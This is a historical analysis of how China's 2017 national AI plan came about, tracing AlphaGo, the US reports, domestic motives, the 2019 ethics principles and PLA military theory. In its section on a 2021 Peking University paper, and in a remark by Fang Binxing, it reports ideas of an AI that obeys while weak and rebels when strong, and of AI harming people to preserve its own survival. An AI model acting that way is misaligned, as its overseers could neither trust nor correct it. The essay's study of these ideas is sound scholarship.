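The most important precursor of the 2017 plan was a study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state institution that advises the government on technology. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a former executive vice-president of the academy, led the study. According to the publisher's description of him in *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed the study and played a pivotal role in drafting the national plan.

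Wu Fei, a colleague of Pan's at Zhejiang, gave a detailed chronology in lecture slides, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (2019). In July 2015, Pan discussed "AI 2.0" with Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji, two other senior members of the academy. The academy approved the study on 21 December 2015.

If these dates are right, AlphaGo cannot have caused the study. In July 2015 the program had not yet beaten a professional player. It beat the European champion Fan Hui that October, but DeepMind did not announce the result until late January 2016, five weeks after the academy gave its approval.

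Wu has an interest in this chronology because it makes Wu's colleagues look farsighted. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) also dates the national plan from 2015, but it is not an independent check because Wu and Pan both co-wrote it. The precise approval date is still more credible than a vague claim of early interest would be, because the academy's records could easily contradict it. No evidence for a later start has come to light.

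The study covered AI that learns from big data, "swarm" intelligence that combines many people and machines over the internet, "cross-media" systems that handle text, images and sound together, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous vehicles and other unmanned systems. Gao Wen led the group on cross-media intelligence, and Zheng Nanning led the group on hybrids. Another group studied applications in manufacturing, medicine, cities and other fields.

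AGI was not the study's goal. Pan (2017), in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, described AI 2.0 as "more explainable, robust, open, and general", but generality was only one of these four desirable qualities. Pan also wanted researchers to move from pursuing an intelligent machine to combining machines with people. Pan thought machines might surpass people in specialized fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years.

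### From the match to the plan

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Pan, Xu and Zhou discuss "AI 2.0" |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves the study |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| 22 March 2016 | The AI 2.0 team holds its opening meeting in Beijing |
| Mid-May 2016 | The team submits a proposal for a national AI programme |
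| 17 July 2016 | The team meets to hear the central leaders' comments on the proposal |
| 1 September 2016 | The academy assembles experts to plan a strategy to 2030 |
| 12 October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
| 20 December 2016 | The White House publishes a third report, on AI and the economy |
| March 2017 | China's science minister says that a national AI plan is in preparation |
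| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top player, in Wuzhen, China |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan, dated 8 July |

The version of the Sputnik story that centres on AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie in May 2017 is wrong, because the plan was already well into drafting by then. South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* (2018) gives this version, calling AlphaGo's 3–0 victory a "Sputnik-like moment" and crediting it with prompting the government's campaign to close the gap in AI. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice from September 2016, states that the science ministry had already commissioned the academy to prepare a strategy for China to lead in AI by 2030. In March 2017, Meng (2017), in *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan*, reported that Wan Gang, the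 science minister, expected to release the plan soon after the annual session of the legislature. On 29 June Wan was still promising the plan "soon", according to Ma and Zhang (2017), in *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*.

The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate. The AI 2.0 team held its opening meeting a week after the last game. According to Wu's slides, the team decided there to propose a major national programme to the government, after unnamed leaders had advised that AI research should "lay eggs along the way" (沿途下蛋), meaning produce useful applications before reaching its final goals. As a result, an advisory study that would otherwise have run until 2018 led to a request to the country's leaders within two months.

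Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave a broadly similar official account of the plan's origin at a press briefing on 21 July 2017 (transcript from the State Council Information Office, 国务院新闻办 2017). Li dated the academicians' proposal to July 2016 instead of May, perhaps because the leadership responded in July. He said that the Party centre had quickly accepted the proposal and decided to write a national plan. The plan later went before the State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party.

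Xi Jinping seems to have been personally involved by the summer of 2016. Li quoted Xi's written comments that AI would profoundly change human life and the world. The same sentence appears on Wu's slide about the leaders' response in July 2016 and, with small changes, opens the plan. So Xi probably wrote it in response to the academicians' proposal, after the Lee Sedol match but before the American reports.

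A list of state science projects also suggests that AI rose in importance during this period. The five-year plan of March 2016 named 15 large projects to complete by 2030, including brain research, big data, and smart manufacturing and robotics, but none was devoted to AI. The legislature approved the list on 16 March, the day after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, so its drafters had essentially finished before the match. Zhang (2017) reported in *Major science innovation projects set for this year* that the official number was still 15 a year later. At the July 2017 briefing, Li announced AI as the sixteenth project.

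AlphaGo may have made leaders more receptive to a proposal that AI researchers were already preparing, and the order of events fits this explanation. It fits almost as well with the researchers having persuaded the leaders without AlphaGo, particularly as Xu, a former mayor of Shanghai, had access to senior officials. Officials have quoted only fragments of Xi's comments, none of which mentions Go.

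### What witnesses said about AlphaGo

Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* in July 2017 that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol had galvanized politicians. They were anonymous and, as AI researchers, likely to benefit from the new plan, but they were close to the events and their account fits the dates. It is the best testimony that the match had a political effect, and it should count for more than later retellings by people who were not involved.

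The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, did the most to popularize the Sputnik comparison. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and that it started an AI fever. He also noted that the government's plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, and compared the plan to President Kennedy's call for a Moon landing. The account is good evidence of the mood among Chinese entrepreneurs, whom Lee knew well, but its evidence about the government is mostly the timing of the plan, which the drafting history explains better.

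The Chinese scientist Deng Zhidong used AlphaGo to argue for policies that had little to do with Go. Deng's proposal began with the match, then called for public data centres, Chinese AI chips and new research institutions. Deng wanted China to have its own version of DARPA, the American defence research agency, and an AI laboratory modelled on Los Alamos, where American scientists built the first atomic bomb. Deng argued that the country should approach the task with the determination it had shown in building its own nuclear weapons and first satellite. The proposal warned that competition between states was intensifying and that the United States had again taken the lead, but Deng saw a brief opportunity for China to overtake it.

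The proposed laboratory, though modelled on Los Alamos, was to work on the deep learning of the time, which Deng called "weak AI". Its stated aim was a favourable position in the coming industrial revolution. Deng thought that "strong AI" was still a long way off, and dismissed talk of the singularity, superintelligence and human extinction as sensational. Deng had evidently adopted the idea of competing with America but rejected the ideas about AGI that circulated alongside it.

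Other Chinese experts were less impressed by the match. Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University, compared AlphaGo with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and in hindsight was just another step in the field's progress, according to Fudan Development Institute's *AlphaGo's vitory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*. By the time of the Ke Jie match, even some Go players were calmer. A Go teacher in Wuzhen told MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* that the Lee Sedol match had caused a sense of crisis, but the question now was how AI could help people. Members of the Chinese military took AlphaGo more seriously, as a sign of how machines might one day command in war.

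### The White House reports as a model

The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in October 2016. A third report, on automation and jobs, followed in December. Elsa Kania, an American analyst who helped translate the Chinese plan, told a *New York Times* reporter that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. The article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, describes the Chinese plan as remarkably similar to the American documents. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, more AI students and more foreign experts, and they wanted companies to share more data and technology.

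Some Chinese scholars also present the plan as a response to the American one. Jiang, Xiong and Zhang (2020) write in *我国人工智能如何实现战略突破* that China closely followed the international pace when it issued its plan a year after the United States. At the July 2017 briefing, Li Meng acknowledged that the drafters had studied foreign AI plans and the strategies of large foreign companies. The main lesson Li mentioned was how much foreigners valued talented people.

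But the American reports came too late to have started the planning. China's leaders had accepted the academicians' proposal by July 2016, and the academy was already working on a strategy by 1 September, six weeks before the first report. The Obama administration had announced its AI initiative in May 2016 and held public workshops that summer, so Chinese officials may have known that reports were coming. Even so, the AI 2.0 team presented its research plans on 22 March, before the American initiative began. The plans covered the same five technical fields that the State Council adopted in 2017.

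American influence is therefore more likely in the rest of the plan, which the drafters had nine months to revise after the first reports came out. The table compares the three American reports with DigiChina's translation of the Chinese plan.

| Subject | White House reports, 2016 | Chinese plan, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Economic growth, public benefit and continued American leadership in AI research | Economic growth, better public services, stronger defence and world-leading AI by 2030 |
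| Workforce | More AI specialists; education and support for workers who lose their jobs | New AI degrees, recruitment abroad, programming in schools and retraining |
| Data | Shared data sets for training and testing AI | Public data sets and open-source platforms |
| People and machines | Research on collaboration between people and AI | "Hybrid enhanced intelligence" as one of five main technical fields |
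| Safety | Research on testing, reliability and protection from attack | Safety testing, certification and accountability for designers |
| General AI | A long-term research aim, probably decades away | One disputed phrase in a list of research topics |
| Superintelligence | A possible long-term danger that should have little effect on current policy | No mention |

The similarities in education, data and testing do not prove copying. Almost any government that wanted to promote AI in 2017 would have decided to train more specialists and make more data available. The AI 2.0 team was already working on collaboration between people and machines before the American reports appeared.

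The long-term risks are a better test, because they are not a standard part of an industrial plan. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described the idea of an intelligence explosion and mentioned human extinction as the worst outcome that some people feared. The accompanying research plan had a passage on keeping self-modifying AI safe, which recommended research on ways to confine such a system during testing and on systems that could infer human values. None of this is in the Chinese plan. If its drafters used the American reports as a model, they took the parts on economic policy but not those on superintelligence.

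That choice would have been consistent with American advice. The White House experts concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy and that governments could best prepare by dealing with existing problems of safety, security and privacy. A Chinese official who agreed with them would have had no reason to put superintelligence in a national plan.

One passage in the plan probably does reflect the American reports. It states that the major developed countries treat AI as a major strategy for raising their competitiveness and protecting their security, and are hurrying to issue plans. The United States was the obvious example in 2017. Foreign plans gave the drafters an argument for urgency, whether or not they borrowed any of the proposals.

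Kania's remark appeared in a *New York Times* article about American neglect of AI under President Trump. Several of the people quoted in the article wanted more federal leadership or money for the field, so the claim that China had taken up an abandoned American plan helped their case. In an August 2017 analysis, Kania put more weight on Chinese leaders' belief that technological innovation was central to international competition.

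### The domestic explanation

Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, explained the plan differently two weeks after its release. In DigiChina's analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), he called the plan a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Chinese planners first identify the main problem of a historical period, then derive smaller problems from it and assign policies to solve them. In 2017 the main problem was that the economy could not yet meet people's material needs, and AI was one of the proposed remedies.

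Creemers compared the AI plan to a child's wish list for Santa Claus, rather than to the Moon landing, which had a single, clear goal. Some phrases, he said, were there only to satisfy particular government departments. The comparison is fair, since the State Council wanted AI in farms, factories, courts, hospitals, schools and old people's homes, and gave none of them clear priority. But Creemers did not think the plan was empty, because officials had spent political capital on it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out.

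In the same analysis, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster pointed to a bureaucratic motive. The science ministry was losing influence, and a plan that connected AI to almost every other state science programme would keep it relevant. The State Council did put the office for implementing the plan inside the ministry. Triolo and Webster doubted that government scientists would lead Chinese AI in practice, because private companies had more data and could pay higher salaries.

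Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the plan largely gathered existing programmes. The plan's text supports this. Under its "1+N" arrangement, the "1" was the new AI megaproject and the "N" was work on chips, supercomputers, robotics, brain science and quantum computing that other programmes already funded. The oldest of these, a project for chips and basic software, dated from a 2006 science plan. The State Council also told officials to make full use of existing funds and research bases, and gave no total for new central spending.

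Ding's point weakens the idea of a sudden change of course, but a plan that reorganizes old programmes can still have large effects. Local governments soon promised money of their own. By early 2018, according to the *New York Times* article, one had pledged $5 billion for AI and Beijing had committed $2 billion to an AI industrial park. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes the 27-member committee that the science ministry created in November 2017 to advise on the plan. Pan became its head and Gao Wen a member, so the people who had designed the AI 2.0 study went on to advise the government on its results.

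China also had economic reasons, independent of any American example, to want AI. Its population was ageing and its growth had slowed. *中国人工智能的未来之路* (McKinsey, 2017), a paper for a March 2017 forum where foreign executives meet senior Chinese officials, argued that automation could raise productivity as the supply of young workers shrank. The State Council made similar arguments four months later. The Council also wanted AI to detect changes in the public's thinking and mood in time to preserve social stability, an aim that owes more to the Party's concern with political control than to DeepMind.

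### The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set goals for three dates, including a minimum size for the AI industry by each. "Core" output means AI products and services, while "related" output includes output from the industries that use or supply them.

| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion | More than 1 trillion |
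| 2025 | Major theoretical breakthroughs; some technologies and applications world-leading | More than 400 billion | More than 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall | More than 1 trillion | More than 10 trillion |

The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. Reaching it would have required growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. For related industries, the implied rate falls from 38% a year in the first period to 15% in the second. Planners who expected AGI or an intelligence explosion before 2030 would hardly have forecast slower growth in the last five years. The figures fit the normal development of a young industry, but they are weak evidence of what individual drafters believed, because they are minimums and such targets are common in Chinese industrial plans.

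The best-known target may also sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese. DigiChina translates it as China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The Chinese phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心. 主要 can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the" from "a", so "a major world centre for AI innovation" is an equally possible translation. Only DigiChina's wording implies a single winner, but the target aims for the top rank under either translation because it also calls for world-leading AI overall.

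### Competition, control and superintelligence

Competition between states is prominent in the plan. The State Council lists building a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) among the plan's purposes in the second sentence, and soon calls AI a new focus of international competition. It says China must seize the strategic initiative because the country's security and competitive position have become more complicated. It also wants AI used in military command, war-gaming and weapons, and tells civilian and military researchers to share their results.

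At the July briefing a reporter asked what the plan meant for American dominance in AI. Li Meng replied that China was not trying to challenge any particular country. This was a diplomatic answer, and the plan's language about seizing the initiative is better evidence of what its drafters thought.

This competition is not an AGI race, because the plan mentions neither a decisive invention nor a permanent advantage for the winner. The first-mover advantage it refers to could come from patents, technical standards, skilled workers and successful companies, and rivals could later reduce it. The drafters also expected China to draw even with the leaders before overtaking them, which would be an odd strategy if they thought coming second even once would be fatal.

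The plan gives much less space to safety, but it treats safety as a task for government. It calls for rules on who is responsible when AI causes harm, emergency measures for complex situations, and tests of a system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability, meaning how well people can understand its decisions. It also calls for supervision of both the design of algorithms and their use. The dangers it discusses are breaches of privacy, misuse of data, cyberattacks, and effects on jobs and social ethics. It repeatedly asks for "controllable" AI but does not describe a system escaping control, unless the obscure phrase "robot alienation" refers to this.

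Despite this silence, the argument about losing control of AI had reached Chinese policymakers. The McKinsey paper told them that AlphaGo had made some people afraid that humanity would create machines it could not control. Deng named Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among those who were worried. In 2016, Pan illustrated the attention that AlphaGo had attracted by citing scientists' warnings that AI could end the human race.

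Li Meng gave the clearest sign that officials knew the ideas and had set them aside. When a television reporter at the briefing asked what "new-generation" AI meant, Li said that experts abroad generally divided AI into weak, strong and super. Strong AI would come very close to human intelligence but would first need breakthroughs in brain science, and most foreign experts did not expect it until around 2050. Super AI might follow after further advances. Li said the new plan concerned AI based on big data, together with some methods inspired by the brain.

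Li's scheme closely resembles the one in Western writing on superintelligence. A popular essay by the American blogger Tim Urban had used the same three stages, and a Chinese translation spread widely online in 2015, though nothing indicates where Li found the stages. By July 2017, a senior official could present ideas about AGI and superintelligence to the national press as ordinary expert opinion. Li placed both some 20 years after the plan's final date, and did not suggest that either might be dangerous or that China needed to reach them first.

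## 2018 to 2022: the leaders' study session, ethics principles, military theory and early AGI research

On 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council published its AI plan, the Politburo held its first study session on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University, who had led part of the AI 2.0 study, gave the lecture. The Politburo did not hold another session on AI until April 2025, as CSET notes in its translation of the later one.

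Xi Jinping spoke afterwards. According to the Xinhua readout in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), he called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" (头雁) effect, meaning that other technologies and industries would follow it. He said China needed AI to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of research and said the country should keep core technologies in its own hands. Most of the speech concerned the economy and public services, including hospitals, elderly care and policing.

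Xi was talking about rivalry, but not about a race with a single winner. He wanted China in the "front ranks" of AI theory, a position that several countries can share. He also had a recent reason, unrelated to AGI, to worry about core technologies and China's overreliance on American chips. In April 2018 the US government had banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations.

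Risk took up much less of the speech. Xi told officials to analyse and prevent AI's potential risks, to keep the technology "secure, reliable, and controllable", and to strengthen research on its legal, ethical and social problems. He did not name the risks in the published version.

Xi's list of AI's new characteristics, which runs from deep learning to autonomous operation, closely follows one in the opening paragraphs of the 2017 plan. Nothing in the readout can be traced to Western writing on AGI.

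Xinhua reported only that Gao explained the subject in his lecture and offered opinions and suggestions, and that the Politburo listened carefully and held a discussion. Its report is nonetheless the most extensive public account of the session, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The absence of AGI from the report is therefore only weak evidence that nobody in the room mentioned it.

### What the legislators heard

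A lecture to China's legislators that same week is better documented. On 26 October, according to CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, Tan Tieniu addressed the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Tan was a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The text of his lecture appears in English as Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, and covers all three of the Western ideas.

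Tan called human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal" of AI, and the move from specialized to general AI an inevitable trend. His evidence for the trend was foreign: the American research plan of 2016, the ambitions of DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, and a general AI laboratory that Microsoft had opened in 2017. But Tan told the legislators that general AI was still at its starting stage, and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's earlier slumps.

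Tan described two camps on the danger of AI, an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". The devil camp thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could cause a third world war, two claims that Elon Musk had made on Twitter. Tan also summarized *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions had published that February. He took its warnings about digital, physical and political security seriously, but he listed the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years as a popular misconception.

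In the lecture, Tan used the word *shikong*, loss of control, for a social problem that AI might cause, not for machines escaping human control. It appears in a list with legal uncertainty, declining moral standards and lost privacy. The Chinese items are matching four-character phrases, each containing 失 ("lose").

Tan's section on international competition opens with the claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He quoted it without attribution; Vladimir Putin had made it famous in 2017. The legislators thus heard something close to the idea of an AGI race, but it was about AI in general and came from a Russian president instead of an American AI company. Tan then discussed European investment plans, Japanese policy and the Trump administration's defence strategy.

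Tan also cited an Oxford report that put China's AI capabilities at roughly half those of the United States. The report was almost certainly Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. If so, Tan was using a Western study of China's AI ambitions, published only months earlier, to show Chinese legislators how far behind China was.

Western readers soon heard about the lecture's more ambitious side. In early 2019, slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), an American organization concerned with existential risk, quoted almost the same sentence about general AI as an inevitable trend and presented it as a sign that AGI was entering public discussion in China. It was, but Tan had also spent much of the lecture telling legislators to lower their expectations of AI.

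### The ethics principles of 2019

The words "AGI" and "superintelligence" appear in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the supporters included Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industrial league with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its members.

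Under the heading "Long-term Planning", the Beijing AI Principles encourage continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". They also call for international cooperation to "avoid malicious AI race", but do not specify who might be racing or towards what, so the phrase could cover companies cutting corners as well as states competing for AGI.

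TechNode's article *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) compared the Beijing principles with those that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted the same week. The article found the OECD's text bland and credited the Chinese drafters, a group of institutions, with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence. These institutions had gone further on this subject than the Western governments.

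The most likely model for the Beijing text is the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute drew up with AI researchers in California in 2017. They include a section on longer-term issues, including superintelligence, and a principle called "race avoidance". Zeng must have known them, because in 2018 he and two colleagues published *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a comparison of existing codes from around the world. But the Beijing drafters left out the most alarming parts, the references to existential risks and the strict controls on AI that improves itself. They did include the phrase "community of common destiny", one of Xi's favourites in foreign policy.

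Officials close to AI policy also knew the Asilomar principles. In 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, published a white paper on AI *anquan*, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The paper's introduction traces concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in 1942 to the Asilomar principles, which Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed.

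On 17 June, three weeks after the Beijing principles, China issued eight national ones. They came from an expert committee that the science ministry had set up and that included Zeng. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, described them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. AGORA, a database of AI policy, classes all eight as aspirational in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

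The national text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but the last of its eight principles, on "agile governance", calls for continuing research on the potential risks of "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能) in the future, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. This sentence is nearly the same as one in the Beijing principles, including the purpose clause, but it uses a vaguer term in place of the three specific ones.

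The change is a small but unusually clear example of a Western idea entering a Chinese official document. A concern from the Asilomar meeting probably reached the government-backed text through Zeng's draft. The official wording leaves out the foreign vocabulary, and it had little force because the committee did not say who should do the research or what developers should do about the results.

### The Peking University paper

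In June 2021 the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal published the most detailed Chinese discussion of AGI risk from these years. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out where the dangers might come from and how to reduce them. One of its seven authors is Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018.

Liu and colleagues give three sources of danger: people may be unable to interpret an AGI system's decisions, its algorithms and hardware may fail, and it may develop an autonomous will that people cannot control. On the third, they describe a system that designs its own rules of evolution, improves itself repeatedly and ends up far beyond human understanding, which is the idea Good and Bostrom call an intelligence explosion.

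Liu and colleagues clearly drew on Western work. Nine of their 23 references are Western, including Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. They cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* five times and every other work once.

The borrowing also goes well beyond the five citations.

| Subject | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Cites Bostrom there? |
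|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that obeys while weak and rebels when strong | "Treacherous turn" (背叛转折) | "Treacherous turn" | Yes |
| Ways to choose a machine's motives | Direct specification, domesticity, augmentation, indirect normativity | The same four | Yes |
| Goals that a machine takes too literally | Told to keep people smiling, it stimulates their muscles | Told to make people smile, it paralyses their faces into a smile | In the same paragraph |
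| Testing | Good behaviour in early tests does not prove later reliability | The same argument | No |
| Giving a machine human values | Evolutionary algorithms, then reinforcement learning, then the way people acquire values | The same three, in the same order | Only on brain emulation |
| Intelligence explosion | Catastrophe by default, unless people design a controlled one | Catastrophe as a plausible default; can people achieve a "controlled detonation"? | No |

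The four ways of choosing motives are the clearest match. *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's guide to that part of the book, lists the same four and uses the same example, Asimov's laws of robotics.

The borrowing may also explain a confusing passage in the paper. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the passage a ramble because it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then abruptly concludes that only whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, could do it. In his twelfth chapter, Bostrom goes through the same options one by one and observes that the human way of acquiring values may suit only machines that copy the human brain. Liu and colleagues seem to have compressed a survey of several methods into two paragraphs, so it reads like a contradiction.

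The sentence Western readers know best comes at the end. Liu and colleagues write that if an intelligence explosion happens once AI has reached a certain level, the default result will inevitably be catastrophic. They want people to design a controlled explosion, setting the initial conditions to get a particular desired result or at least an acceptable one. Bostrom's ninth chapter begins with the same points in the same order. The Chinese passage has no citation, but it is very unlikely to have been written independently.

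Bostrom was tentative about existential catastrophe, but Liu and colleagues wrote that it was certain. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that such a catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome. Liu and colleagues may have been more worried than Bostrom, or may just have lost the qualification while paraphrasing. Carelessness is the better guess, because the rest of their paper gives calm advice on technical standards and training more specialists.

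The warning that Wasil and Durgin quote is good evidence that the idea of a catastrophic intelligence explosion had reached senior Chinese scientists, but it is not evidence that they independently came to the same conclusion as Western scientists.

### How far the paper's ideas went

Gao had briefed the leadership and was willing to put his name to a warning about AGI. The paper came out more than two years after his lecture, so it does not show that he gave the Politburo the same warning. He was also the last of seven authors, a place that often goes to the head of a research group, and may have contributed little to the text.

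Huang Tiejun, the sixth author, is a more likely source of the interest in AGI. In January 2015 he published a newspaper article, which the paper cites, on whether people could build a "super brain". According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental obstacle, expected machines to improve themselves, and thought it would be clear by 2025 whether they could surpass people. He was hopeful about the result but admitted that it might bring devils instead of angels. Huang could have read *Superintelligence*, which had come out in English six months earlier. He closed the article with a line from Alan Turing, in his own Classical Chinese translation.

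The dangers the paper describes come largely from Bostrom, but its expected route to AGI comes from Huang's own research. Liu and colleagues expected AGI to come from "brain-like machines", hardware that imitates biological nerve cells, rather than from the neural networks then in use. They also worried about machines becoming conscious, which matters little to Bostrom's argument because a machine can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

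Chinese scientists disagreed about whether to build AGI. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream researchers were not pursuing strong AI and should not try to build it. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not stop at weak AI and that the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable. Liu and colleagues summarize both positions and complain that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely thought about AGI safety.

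The Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for the work as part of a project on AI *anquan* and technological self-reliance. State money therefore supported the study of AGI risk, but the effect on spending was modest because the subject was only one topic in a broader project. Liu and colleagues asked for little more than continued attention, standards, international cooperation and training.

Fang Binxing, the engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might evolve to the point of harming people to defend their own "right to survive" (translated by Wasil and Durgin). That August, two scholars at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science published papers on technological catastrophe in the same journal issue. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, treated strong AI as the major future risk and doubted that ethical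 codes or self-regulation by companies could contain it. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, was concerned with "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识), discoveries that make catastrophe possible, and wanted countries to move from competition to cooperation.

Liu Yidong's argument applied to dangerous science of every kind, so it did not depend on AGI, and he blamed trade wars and arms races for making matters worse. A Chinese reader could therefore have learned to fear uncontrollable technology from Liu, a historian of science, without reading Bostrom. However, the evidence suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion came from the West.

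### "Intelligentized" war

Unlike these scholars, who worried about losing control of machines, some Chinese officers were asking when commanders should hand control to them. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes modern warfare as passing from a mechanized stage to an "informatized" one, which depends on networks and sensors, and then to an "intelligentized" one (智能化), which depends on AI. Xi endorsed the term at the Party Congress of October 2017, when he called for faster military intelligentization. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

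Two studies from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are the best-known English accounts of the early theory. Elsa Kania wrote *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) from the PLA's own publications, and Gregory Allen based *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) partly on conversations at conferences in China. Both describe what officers and officials thought before large language models, so they are now historical sources rather than guides to what the PLA can do today.

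Kania found that AlphaGo had made a strong impression on the PLA, which held seminars on the military implications of its match. Because Go is a contest of strategy, officers reasoned that a machine able to beat the best players might also help to plan campaigns and choose between courses of action. DeepMind's work influenced them directly, but as an example of machine judgement, and they did not take up the company's aim of building AGI.

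The United States was a larger influence. Chinese officers closely followed the Third Offset Strategy, an American effort announced in 2014 to keep a military lead through robotics, autonomous systems and cooperation between soldiers and machines. They also studied Deep Green, a DARPA project to help commanders simulate the possible results of their decisions. In Kania's account, the PLA feared that American advances would leave it a generation behind, and hoped that AI would let it overtake a stronger rival. Allen found Chinese officials well informed about American debates on AI and security.

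The phrase "battlefield singularity" is Kania's rendering of an idea from Chen Hanghui, then at an army command college in Nanjing. In March 2016, the month of the Lee Sedol match, Chen predicted that combat would speed up until it reached a "singularity" (奇点), when human brains could no longer keep up and armies would have to hand much of their decision-making to machines.

The word "singularity" almost certainly came from Kurzweil's book, whose Chinese title (奇点临近) contains it. Chen kept Kurzweil's idea of change accelerating past human understanding but applied it much more narrowly. Kurzweil described machines far more intelligent than people transforming all of human life, whereas Chen's singularity requires only machines that are faster than officers at particular tasks. Such machines had existed in air defence for decades. The American analyst Thomas Adams had already made a military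 version of the argument in 2001, when he wrote that weapons would become too fast and numerous for people to direct.

Under this theory, if one army gains speed by letting machines decide, its opponent has to do the same or lose. The pressure resembles that of an AGI race, except that faster command might win a battle or even a war but would not give the winner a permanent lead. Officers could also plan for a battlefield singularity without believing that AI would improve itself, or that general AI was possible at all.

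It also reverses the usual argument about loss of control, since Chen's commanders deliberately give up control to avoid being too slow. According to Allen, a senior executive at the arms manufacturer Norinco made a similar forecast at a Beijing security forum in October 2018. The executive, Zeng Yi (not the Zeng Yi who drafted the ethics principles), expected autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025 and people to disappear from the battlefield.

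Allen heard several Chinese officials worry about an arms race in AI, and about machines making it easier to start a conflict by mistake. Their concern was about weapons that armies would soon have, and American generals had similar concerns. Chinese military writers later discussed AGI by name, for example in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article from the PLA's newspaper.

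### Chinese routes to general AI

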